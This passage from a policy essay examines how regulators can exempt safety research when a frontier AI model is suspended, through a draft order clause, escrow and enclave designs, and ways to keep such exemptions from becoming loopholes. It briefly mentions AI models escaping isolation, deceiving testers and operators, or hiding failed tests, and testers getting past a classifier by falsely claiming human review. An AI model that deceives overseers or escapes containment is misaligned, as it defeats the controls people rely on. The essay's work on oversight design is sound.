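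Requiring researchers to show that no safer method exists may not solve the problem. Lipsitch objected to this requirement in the 2017 virus policy because some questions are so specific that only a dangerous experiment can answer them. For example, only a risky experiment can establish whether one particular strain will easily become transmissible, but the answer may not be very useful. Similarly, a lab could always say that it can learn how the suspended model behaves only by using it, so the reviewer also has to ask whether anyone needs to know.

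Supporters of an exemption can reply that the company still holds the weights during a research ban, and that if nobody may test the model, officials will have little new evidence when they decide whether to end the suspension. Experiments also vary greatly in risk. A working group of US government advisers concluded in NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight, but also that some studies should not happen at all because their potential benefits did not justify their risks.

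Which side is right depends on the danger behind the order.

| Danger | Does safety research carry it too? | Exemption that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders get past the public filters | Very little, if the researchers already work behind those filters | Any safety work by named staff and evaluators |
| Someone steals the weights | Yes, if research requires more copies or more people with direct access | Work through an interface on servers that already hold the weights |
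| An insider misuses the model | Yes, especially with versions that do not refuse requests | A few named people, with full logs and a second person's approval |
| The model does harm by itself | Yes, if its actions can reach outside systems | Listed work on isolated machines |
| The model may defeat its isolation | Yes | Existing records and saved activations only |
| AI speeds up its own development | Yes when researchers use the model as a tool, much less when they study it | Study of the model, without using it for research coding |

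The June order is the easiest case for an exemption, at least with regard to the jailbreak. Officials who also feared that the weights would reach foreign intelligence services could have limited copying and still allowed research on existing servers.

The opponents are right that no one should run a model that might escape its isolation, however useful the replay, until someone has built a container that can hold it. It will be difficult to decide which models these are, even when a model has escaped before. A machine with no network connection may still hold a model that escaped through one, but removing the connection is not enough if the model tricked an employee into carrying something out.

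### What pause and treaty proposals permit

A pause on frontier AI could last much longer than a suspension of one model, perhaps years rather than weeks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI development or could undermine the treaty's verification methods. These restrictions are meant to be as limited as possible, preventing more capable general models while allowing safe and beneficial narrow ones.

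This approach is closest to an exemption by purpose, except that the test is what the research contributes to, regardless of the researcher's intent. A study of how an existing model deceives its testers should normally be acceptable. A method that explains how the model reasons is harder to classify, because engineers might use it to build a better model. Red-teaming the treaty's inspection methods could also count as endangering them, even though inspectors need to know their weaknesses. The drafters would do well to permit that work explicitly and have researchers report their findings privately to the inspectors.

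The proposal calls for non-invasive checks that researchers are not working on restricted topics. It also mentions a whitelist and treats novel AI methods or algorithms as evidence of restricted research. This check is practical because an inspector can compare a method with an approved list without judging anyone's motives. But safety researchers also invent methods, and they would need a way to register a new one before using it. Otherwise, an inspector could mistake it for a violation.

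The treaty is supposed to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. An exemption limited to urgent work would suit such a long pause poorly. Very little alignment research is urgent in any given week, but a pause of several years would achieve much less if researchers could not do that work. Proposals for waiting periods avoid this problem because the waits last only weeks or months and generally leave researchers free to study the new model.

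### A model clause

The clause below suits an order that stops everyone from running a named model after an incident or a safeguard failure. "Agency" means the regulator, and "Company" means the lab. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. On receiving this order, the Company must preserve the Model's weights, checkpoints, safeguards, instructions, tool settings and related logs, and must stop automatic deletion of them.
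2. Up to 30 people of any nationality, including outside evaluators, may do the work in lines 3 and 4 from the first hour, once the Company has sent their names to the Agency.
3. They may read and analyse preserved records, using any model that this order does not suspend.
4. They may run the Model to replay the incident with simulated tool replies, to attack, repair and test its safeguards, including on harmless requests, and to record or alter its activations.
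5. They may run the Model only on machines with no route to an outside network, after two of them have checked the isolation, and the Company must log every run.
6. If the Model monitors other AI systems, it may continue for up to 48 hours while the Company replaces it or stops those systems, unless the Agency suspects the Model itself of harmful conduct.
7. This order does not suspend safeguards, monitors or probes that the named people build under it, but the Company must get the Agency's approval before using them outside the isolated machines.
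8. The Agency must decide a request for other safety work within 72 hours, weighing its benefit, its added risk and any safer method. If the Agency misses the deadline, the work stays forbidden and its head must decide within another 48 hours.
9. The Agency may withdraw any permission in lines 2 to 8 immediately by giving written reasons.
10. This order expires after 30 days unless the Agency renews it with new written findings and states what evidence would end it. The permissions last as long as the suspension, and the Company must preserve the evidence for one year after it ends.

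The duty to preserve evidence comes first because lost evidence may be impossible to recover. It covers safeguards and tool settings as well as weights, because an incident cannot be reproduced from the weights alone. Preserving evidence doesn't require running the model, so a regulator can keep this duty even if they reject every other permission. If the order responds to a threat of theft, the Company should keep the weights where they are and avoid making extra copies.

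The limit of 30 people makes access easy to inspect and leaves room for engineers, investigators and outsiders, though a large lab may need more. Naming people regardless of nationality avoids the problem the June letter created, but an order under export law would also have to grant any licences they need. The Company can begin as soon as it sends the names, because waiting for the Agency to approve each person could use up the first days of the investigation.

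Reading records has its own line because it is much less risky than running the model. Permission to use another model to read them matters when there are millions of transcripts. The short list of activities that require the suspended model includes sending it harmless requests, so that engineers can measure false alarms, and altering its activations, so that interpretability researchers can test causes as well as record patterns. The list leaves out fine-tuning, research coding and tests on the live internet. These may still be worthwhile, but they need a separate decision because fine-tuning can create a more dangerous copy, research coding can advance the next model, and live tests can reach people outside the lab.

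The isolation requirement applies only when somebody runs the suspended model, so investigators can begin reading logs before an isolated machine is ready. A large model needs many connected processors, and a lab that has not prepared an isolated group of them cannot use the replay permission in the first hour. Two people check the isolation because a single configuration error can expose real systems. If the Agency thinks the model could defeat this isolation, it should delete the permission to run the model and keep the permission to read records.

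The 48 hours for monitoring are like the 737 MAX order's allowance for planes already in the air. They give the Company time to switch to a fallback. The allowance applies only if nobody suspects the monitor itself, because a model that has just deceived its operators should not keep checking other models' work. In that case the Company has to switch immediately or stop the systems the model was watching.

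The exemption's line on newly built tools keeps a broad rule on derived models from suspending the repair. Engineers still need approval to install such a tool elsewhere, because a small model trained on a dangerous one may have learned more than its builders intended.

For other requests, the Agency has 72 hours, one-sixth the length of the June suspension. The first announced exceptions to the gain-of-function pause came after about two months. The test weighs risk as well as benefit, so a low-risk study does not have to be urgent to qualify. If the Agency misses the deadline, the work still cannot go ahead, as in a clinical hold. This protects the public from unreviewed experiments, while the automatic referral to the Agency's head makes it harder for officials to refuse by doing nothing. Epstein also supports involving someone above the first reviewer, because higher-level review can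 reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Permission can be withdrawn if new evidence of danger emerges.

The expiry date applies to the suspension itself, because if only the exemption expired, the researchers would lose access while the ban continued. Thirty days should be enough for many records reviews and partial replays, but the Agency can renew the order if a difficult repair takes longer. The time limit should not depend on the Agency's promise to finish quickly. In 2012, flu researchers began a voluntary pause that was supposed to last 60 days, and it lasted a year.

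## Having an outside party hold or run the model

Under the model clause, the suspended model stays on the lab's own machines, and the lab's own staff check the isolation and keep the logs. A regulator who has just watched the lab lose control of a test may not accept this arrangement. The alternative is escrowed access, in which an outside party holds or runs the model and permits only agreed uses. This could let safety work continue when the regulator no longer trusts the lab to do it alone. But it also gives someone else the chance to steal the model or block access to it.

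### Sealed weights with a custodian

The lab computes a short fingerprint of the weights file, encrypts the file and gives it to a custodian, such as a national laboratory. It then deletes or locks its other copies. Someone other than the custodian keeps the decryption key, so the custodian can't run the model. When the suspension ends, the custodian returns the file and the lab checks it against the fingerprint.

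Nobody can run a sealed model, so reading logs is the only one of the five levels of access that remains. Sealing the model preserves evidence for a later investigation, which is useful if the regulator fears that the lab will alter the model or secretly keep using it.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can copy to a custodian in about half an hour. Finding a custodian that both the lab and the regulator accept would take much longer. The seal is also hard to enforce because the whole model fits on a portable disk. An inspector can confirm that the custodian's copy is genuine but can't prove that the lab kept no other copy.

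*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes *model locking* to solve this problem. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the model would work only in authorised environments until an oversight body issued a key. Model locking can't help with a model that a lab has already trained on ordinary chips.

Encryption also makes the key as valuable as the model. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which describes an encrypted file format for models, assumes that a trustworthy system manages the keys and treats protecting that system as out of scope. A thief who gets both the file and the key can decrypt the model, and if the only key is lost, nobody can recover the evidence.

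### A key that needs two parties

The lab and the regulator can split the key so that neither can open the file alone. Suppose the key is a number *k* between 0 and *N* − 1. A program picks a random number *r* from the same range and gives it to the lab. The regulator gets:

*s* = *k* − *r* (mod *N*)

Here "mod *N*" means that the numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. Adding *r* and *s* recovers the key, but someone with only one of the numbers can learn nothing about it.

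The lab proposes a study and the regulator reviews it. If the regulator approves, both send their shares of the decryption key to the machine that will run the study. The machine decrypts the weights, runs the study and erases the key. The level of access depends on the study, and could range from one replay to a fine-tuning run. Whoever controls the machine could copy the decrypted weights, so this design also needs a supervised facility or a secure remote service. If one is ready, the lab and regulator could set up the split key within days.

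*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes ways to split the model itself, for example by dividing each parameter into shares and computing on them. No party would then hold the whole model, even while it runs. But Charnock and colleagues think such privacy tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations. Splitting only the key adds almost nothing to the running time.

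The main new risk is deadlock. A lab could refuse a study that might embarrass it, and a regulator under political pressure could refuse one that might show the order was unnecessary. With three shares, any two of which open the file, a court or an independent custodian could hold the third and break the tie. The file could also still be opened if one share were lost.

### A supervised facility

Approved lab staff could also work at a secure site while someone from outside watches. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives an idea of what such a site involves. It calls for isolated networks that run only authorised software and do not connect one site to another. Outbound transfers above a set limit have to travel on encrypted physical media.

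During a suspension, staff would hand in their phones, log in with accounts that expire automatically, and work beside a supervisor, who would also check anything staff wanted to take out. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use escorts, on-site reading rooms and personnel screening.

Researchers at such a site could run the model, read its activations, fine-tune it, and compare two sets of weights without taking either away. The design supports replay, red-teaming and interpretability. It also suits research that changes direction, because someone who sees an odd result can try another experiment immediately. It does not suit live monitoring, which needs a constant flow of data in and out.

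Outside supervisors could probably start work at a lab's existing secure data centre within days. A new site would need processors, power and screened staff, which would take months at least. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years, so a site a government equips quickly will be safe only from weaker attackers.

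A second site also gives thieves a second target. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recall that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta let recipients download the weights, which a supervised facility would forbid, but the leak shows that choosing recipients carefully is not enough.

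Supervisors need enough expertise to understand the work they are watching. A regulator whose staff lack that expertise might borrow people from an evaluation company that also works for the lab's competitors. Charnock and colleagues warn that these evaluators could unintentionally carry know-how from one lab to another.

### A remote service that returns only results

A researcher can also send an experiment to the model without having direct access to it. This usually relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which outsiders compare with the fingerprint they expect before sending the enclave anything secret.

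Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure for a lab and an evaluator who don't want to show each other their secrets:

1. One of them starts the enclave. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
2. Both check the signed fingerprint.
3. Each can provide a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
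4. The lab uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the test, each with its own code.
5. Each reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its code, if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list that can't send data out.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the code, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

During a suspension, the regulator would also have to approve the code. A custodian should start the enclave, because a lab that disliked an experiment could otherwise switch the enclave off.

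Secrecy matters when a regulator tests a repaired safeguard, because a lab that sees the attack prompts can train the safeguard to block those and little else. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside evaluation are particularly poor at protecting evaluators' secrets.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran the first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the parties took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on one evaluation and run it, including only 71 seconds of computing. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reasonably presents the trial as proof that a government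 and a company can share control of an evaluation. However, OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side had yet trusted the system with a real secret.

In 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* announced that Google DeepMind had put a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute tested the model there with unpublished prompts. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google never saw the prompts.

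The pilot would not have satisfied a regulator who distrusted the lab. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI had to accept some Google code that outsiders could not inspect, and that Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. Google was therefore the developer, the cloud provider and part of the checking system. The model also ran on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many connected ones. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind.

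Interpretability researchers can use an enclave too. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. Encryption added 33 to 38 percent to the running time when researchers recorded activations, compared with about 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use. But the recording tool slowed the model far more. In one set of timings, a job that normally took 0.45 seconds took 1.57 seconds with the tool and 2.17 seconds with both the tool and encryption. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company sells the platform that Pour Demain used, but these figures are not favorable to it.

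These trials show that a remote service can let people run a model and read its activations. That would support replay, saved attacks, false-alarm tests and probe training. None of the trials involved fine-tuning. Human red-teamers would find the service frustrating, because they change their approach after every reply and each new program needs approval. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* concludes that the enclave hardware is ready but someone still has to build and test the layer that exposes a model's internals. A lab starting from nothing would probably need months to offer such a service for a frontier model.

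Protecting secrets in an enclave is different from containing a model that tries to escape. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its surroundings, the fingerprint would no longer match and the system would halt. But they also explain that the enclave measures each layer of software as it loads. A model that exploited a flaw in a running program might therefore leave the fingerprint unchanged, so the machine would still need the isolation that the model clause requires.

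### Government testers

Officials already run labs' unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so this design has the longest record. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the two bodies received. They could run versions of the model with full, partial or no safeguards, as well as helpful-only versions. They also received prototypes of new safeguards, live classifier scores, and internal documents describing known weaknesses and exactly which requests the safeguards should block. This is far more than customers get, but it is still mainly permission to run the model, and the list does not include activations or fine-tuning.

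The extra access helped testers discover that they could get past an early classifier by falsely stating that a person had reviewed the request. They also found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in code, which led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing the one flaw. Anthropic credits long collaboration for the more complex discoveries, and the two sides were in contact every day at critical times.

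CAISI has similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part.

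If accounts and contracts were already in place and the order allowed it, testers could start on the day of a suspension. CAISI almost certainly tested Anthropic's repaired safeguard while the June controls were in force. The UK institute had evaluated Claude Mythos in April, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), but in June it would have needed an export licence. A lab that relies on foreign testers should therefore ask for any exemption to name them.

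Government testers can attack a safeguard and check a repair, but they can't take over all of a lab's safety work because they don't know its training code and there are too few of them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable, systematic assessments. Outside testers are also usually given only brief access to a model. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

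Political pressure is a particular worry with CAISI, because it belongs to the department that issued the June letter and decided when to lift the controls. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls the government's review of frontier models "voluntary in name only", since companies that refuse could face export controls. CAISI did praise Fable 5's old safeguards, which was inconvenient for its department, but Anthropic reported that praise without the test results. An order could require testers to publish their results and let a body outside the department repeat the tests.

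### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could also start working inside the lab before anything goes wrong. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the White House wants frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December. Evaluators who already had passes and accounts could supervise permitted research from the first day of a cutoff, without anyone moving the weights. Both plans are too new to have a track record.

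The best precedent is the eleven weeks METR staff spent inside Anthropic, where they saw evidence that the company then redacted from the public report. Evaluators inside a company may therefore learn a great deal that the public cannot check, and they may also depend on the company's goodwill. Trask and colleagues observe that full copies of frontier weights tend to go only to evaluators with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees.

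*Auditor in a box* proposes making some of these checks routine by running an open-source language model inside an enclave, where it would repeatedly examine a lab's internal practices. The enclave would prove which program was running. During a suspension, the model could read the job logs every day and report unapproved runs without showing the logs to officials. It couldn't report a run that the lab had left out of the logs.

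### What exists and how the designs compare

No lab or government appears to have announced a full escrow of a frontier model, in which a custodian controls the weights and the lab can't use them without consent. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark, though they write that some get direct access to weights for other high-stakes tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* announces a research programme on protecting weights without making models slower or less reliable.

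The set-up times in the table are rough estimates and assume that everyone cooperates.

| Design | Access it gives | Safety work it supports | Set-up time | Main new risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed weights | Logs only, while sealed | Preserving evidence | Hours to copy; weeks or more to agree on a custodian | Lost key; theft from a second site |
| Split key | Any level both parties approve | Any study both parties approve | Days, if a secure machine is ready | Either party can block the work |
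| Supervised facility | Every level, but nobody may remove the file | Replay, red-teaming, interpretability, fine-tuning, comparing weights | Days at the lab's site; months or more at a new one | Insiders; supervisors who lack the skills; theft from a new site |
| Remote service | Running the model and activations; fine-tuning untested | Replay, saved attacks, false-alarm tests, probes | Months for a frontier model | Slow reviews; secrets hidden in results |
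| Government testers | Mainly running the model | Red-teaming and checking repairs | Same day with an agreement; weeks without | Too few staff; political pressure |

### A worked example

Suppose a lab needs to replay an incident 150 times and do one fine-tuning run to make a copy of the model that misbehaves more often, so that engineers can test a monitor on it. The lab could use a supervised facility or a remote service. Assume both already exist and hold the weights, and each has ten machines that can run the model. If a replay takes two hours, 150 replays take 30 hours on ten machines. The fine-tuning run occupies all ten for another 24 hours.

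The model clause allows the replays to start immediately but gives the regulator 72 hours to decide whether to allow the fine-tuning. We assume that the regulator takes all 72 hours and approves the fine-tuning, which also has to wait for the replays because they provide the training examples.

The facility takes a day to admit the staff. They run 50 replays, study the results, adjust the experiment and continue, with a supervisor beside them. The replays finish after 54 hours. The lab then waits for permission to fine-tune the model, starts fine-tuning at 72 hours and finishes at 96.

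The remote service requires no travel, but the reviewers have to approve every version of the code. If a review takes a day and the investigators revise their code twice, they spend three days waiting. Encryption adds about 7 percent to the running time, so the replays finish after 104 hours. The fine-tuning run would finish after about 130 hours, if the service could do it at all.

Approving each replay separately would be much slower than approving a batch. In the 2024 trial, the parties spent about 27 minutes agreeing on one tiny job with everyone on the same call. At that rate, 150 approvals would take about 67 hours of meetings. Reviewers should approve replays in batches and specify what the investigators may change between runs.

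| | Supervised facility | Remote service |
|---|---|---|
| Replays finished | 54 hours | 104 hours |
| Fine-tuning finished | 96 hours | 130 hours, if possible |
| Who works directly with the model | Approved staff and supervisors | Nobody |
| What can leave | Files a supervisor has checked, and whatever people remember | Results from approved code |
| Whom the regulator must trust | The site's operator and everyone admitted | The chip maker, the cloud provider and the code reviewers |

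Both designs can limit how much data leaves. If each replay produces 100,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, all 150 transcripts take up 60 megabytes. The 2-terabyte model is more than 30,000 times larger. A 1-gigabyte limit would let out every transcript but block the weights.

Activations would not fit under that limit. In the earlier storage example, one layer's activations for a transcript of this length took 2 gigabytes, so 150 transcripts would need 300 gigabytes, or 15 percent of the model's size. Researchers should train their probes inside and take out only the finished probe, which would be about 20 kilobytes.

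Fine-tuning creates the most exposure in either design. Hurel and colleagues, who based their ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, consider the ability to modify a model the riskiest kind of outside access. Fine-tuning also creates a second model, which in this example is deliberately worse behaved than the first. A remote service could test the monitor on the copy, return the scores and delete the copy when the enclave shuts down. At the facility, someone has to make sure that staff destroy the copy or lock it away.

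The facility is faster and the remote service exposes less, but a lab can use either one only if it was built before the order. The June suspension lasted 18 days, probably too short to build either. For an order issued now, the most practical choice is to put outside supervisors in the lab's own data centre, which requires no new site or extra copy of the weights.

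## Keeping a safety exemption from becoming a loophole

Supervisors in the lab's data centre can see what staff run on the suspended model, but they also have to judge whether each use is safety work. A suspended lab has unfinished products and impatient customers, while a small group of its employees are still allowed to use its best model. Other teams will be tempted to bring their work to that group, often without meaning to cheat.

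### How an exemption expands

The simplest way to abuse a safety exemption is to relabel ordinary work. For example, someone might file a product team's fix for a faulty coding agent as a safeguard repair. An inspector would see a new study title attached to the same code, prompts and people as before the order. The number of exempt jobs might also jump in the week that ordinary work stopped. These signs don't prove deceit, because repairing a safeguard involves ordinary programming. The inspector has to ask what question each job was meant to answer and whether its output could answer it.

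Genuine safety research can also make a model more useful. Suppose researchers train a coding agent to stop hiding failed tests. Customers would prefer that agent, and it might finish more tasks. The job logs would look normal, so an inspector would notice the gain only if someone had measured the model's general abilities before and after the training.

The model's outputs can spread too. Red-teaming produces thousands of transcripts, and the answers of a lab's best model are good training data for its next one. To catch this, the inspector should trace files instead of jobs, checking whether any were copied from the isolated machines to training storage or into a product's code.

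Finally, officials may renew a temporary permission out of habit, because only a refusal requires an explanation. They may approve an application that repeats last month's text and only adds names to the staff list, even when nobody can name a result from the previous period.

### Can safety and capability work be separated?

If safety research always improved capability, every safety exemption would be a loophole. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested part of this premise by asking whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety measure general capability instead. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

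They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting all the scores on a common scale in a table *B*, they found the single direction along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, or PC₁. Each model's capability score was its position along that direction:

capability score = *B* · PC₁

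This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is the same, and a negative one means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

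| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; also used in supervision research | 77.7% |
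| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A lab could therefore have improved its scores on the first five simply by training a bigger model, but not on the last two, where more capable models tended to behave worse. The researchers suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics may track capability more than tests of how it behaves, but warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring.

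The models in the study, such as Llama-3 70B, are now far behind the frontier. There were also only 26 of them, so a measured correlation of 62 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent. A correlation across models also doesn't show that a particular safety technique makes a model more capable, because larger models may simply do better at most things, including some that matter for safety. The researchers use the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, to show how much the comparison matters. It can help to compare techniques on one model, but across different models it mostly measures accuracy.

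Defenders of research on supervising strong models could also reply that the work is necessary regardless of its benchmark results, because people will eventually have to check systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues describe this argument and respond that the existing tests don't isolate the safety problem. That is a good criticism of the tests, but it doesn't show that the research is useless.

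Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether safety and capability can be separated. At its release, Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most skilled model at exploiting software, but it showed less restraint in the replays than most other Claude models, so a model can be more skilled without being more restrained. But the Claude agents that studied weak supervisors were looking for a method that would also help train more capable models. Anthropic also seems to have given up some safety for capability when it removed the exercises in accepting failure, partly because it feared they would make Mythos 5 lazy.

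Sorting research by topic is unreliable, but a regulator can measure the effect of a particular change. If staff alter the suspended model, they should test its general abilities before and after. If those abilities improve a lot, the lab should not use the new version outside the exemption without a separate decision. These tests won't work for an interpretability finding, which may improve a future model in ways that nobody can yet measure.

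### The charge that labs use safety to justify racing

Some critics think the relabelling extends to whole companies. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while racing to build self-improving AI. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, also worked on the safetywashing study. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*), so they don't all agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

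Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, objects that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from current models. A drafter who writes only "safety research" leaves open which of these harms the exemption covers.

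According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic answered Coxon's charge by citing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which describes when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The policy's value as evidence is disputed. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally near certain red lines. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement against Anthropic.

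The labs' defenders also argue that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to study the most capable models, and that if it slowed down alone, others would take the lead. Amodei has therefore asked for speed limits that bind every company. The first part of this argument has some support, since nobody without access to Mythos 5 could have corrected Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity incidents. But the same argument could justify nearly any work that keeps a lab in the lead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes the middle position that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

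An inspector cannot determine whether a researcher is sincere and doesn't need to, because a sincere researcher can still run far more experiments than a question requires, and a study can be useful even if the researcher's motives are cynical.

### A test from Antarctic whaling

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) concerns an exemption with this problem. In the 1980s, countries agreed to stop commercial whaling, but the whaling convention still let governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and allowed the meat to be sold. Japan began a research programme in the first season after the ban applied to it, and killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 it began a second programme, JARPA II, which roughly doubled the annual target for minke whales to 850 and added 50 fin whales and 50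 humpbacks. Australia sued in 2010.

The judges asked whether the programme involved scientific research and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They declined to define scientific research or judge whether Japan's objectives were worthwhile. They also set aside officials' private motives. A government could have other reasons for a programme, but the research objectives alone had to justify its scale.

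JARPA II passed the first part of the test because its staff collected and analysed data systematically, but the judges found, by twelve votes to four, that it failed the second.

Much of the judgment concerns how Japan chose its sample sizes. One aim was to detect changes in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. The researchers calculated that detecting a decline of 1.5 percent from a starting rate of 90 percent would require 663 whales a year over six years, but only 87 a year over twelve. They chose the six-year period. Japan had given inconsistent reasons for this choice, though the judges did not call six years unreasonable in itself, and choices like this repeatedly led to a total of about 850. This supported Australia's argument that Japan had fixed the total first and worked backwards.

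A lab could also use replays to get more computing power than its safety work needs. Looking for a behaviour that occurs in 0.1 percent of runs takes about twenty times as many replays as looking for one that occurs in 2 percent, so a team could justify a larger request by claiming an interest in the rarer behaviour. Before approving the number of runs, a reviewer should ask why the team needs to study behaviour that rare.

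The judges' other questions also apply to an AI exemption.

| What the judges examined | What they found | What to ask a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Less harmful methods | No evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales | Could saved logs or another model answer the question? |
| Planned and actual scale | About 450 minke whales killed a year on average, with no change to the plan | If half the runs were enough, why does the plan still request all of them? |
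| Duration | No end date | What result would end the study? |
| Results | Two peer-reviewed papers, neither about the programme's objectives, after about 3,600 minke whales | What has the team learned so far? |
| Cooperation | Little evidence of work with related research projects | Who outside the team has used the findings? |

No single sign is conclusive. Japan blamed the shortfall in its catch partly on a ship fire and on sabotage by activists, and the judges accepted that sabotage could have contributed in some seasons. They also accepted that selling meat to fund research did not by itself disqualify a programme. But the head of Japan's fisheries agency had told legislators that the programme was needed for "a stable supply of minke whale meat", and the judges noted that nearly all the whales killed were minkes.

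The case is also an example of renewal by habit. Japan started the second programme a year before the international scientific committee held its final review of the first. Japan said that waiting would have left a gap in the data. The judges thought Japan's decision not to wait lent support to Australia's claim that its priority was to keep whaling without a pause.

*Australia v. Japan* (Payne, 2014) notes that the judgment left Japan free to conduct future whaling that met the convention's requirements. The test therefore preserves the exemption, and a lab with a well-designed study should pass. The court's procedure, however, would be too slow for a suspension, since almost four years passed between Australia's application and the judgment. An AI regulator would have to apply the test to a written plan before the work starts, and again after a week or two of results.

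### Nuclear experiments under a one-pound limit

The United States suspended nuclear weapons tests on 31 October 1958. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes a safety problem that appeared eight months later. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive as well as nuclear material, and an accident that sets off the explosive at one point should not cause a nuclear explosion. New calculations suggested that the outcome depended heavily on where the explosive was set off, which raised doubts about the safety of four weapon systems already in service.

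Los Alamos proposed experiments that would use real explosive but far too little nuclear material for what people normally call a nuclear explosion. The first shot would contain too little for a chain reaction. The team would then add small amounts until it detected one beginning, and stop below an agreed limit. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Eisenhower that no shot would release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive, and Eisenhower approved the series.

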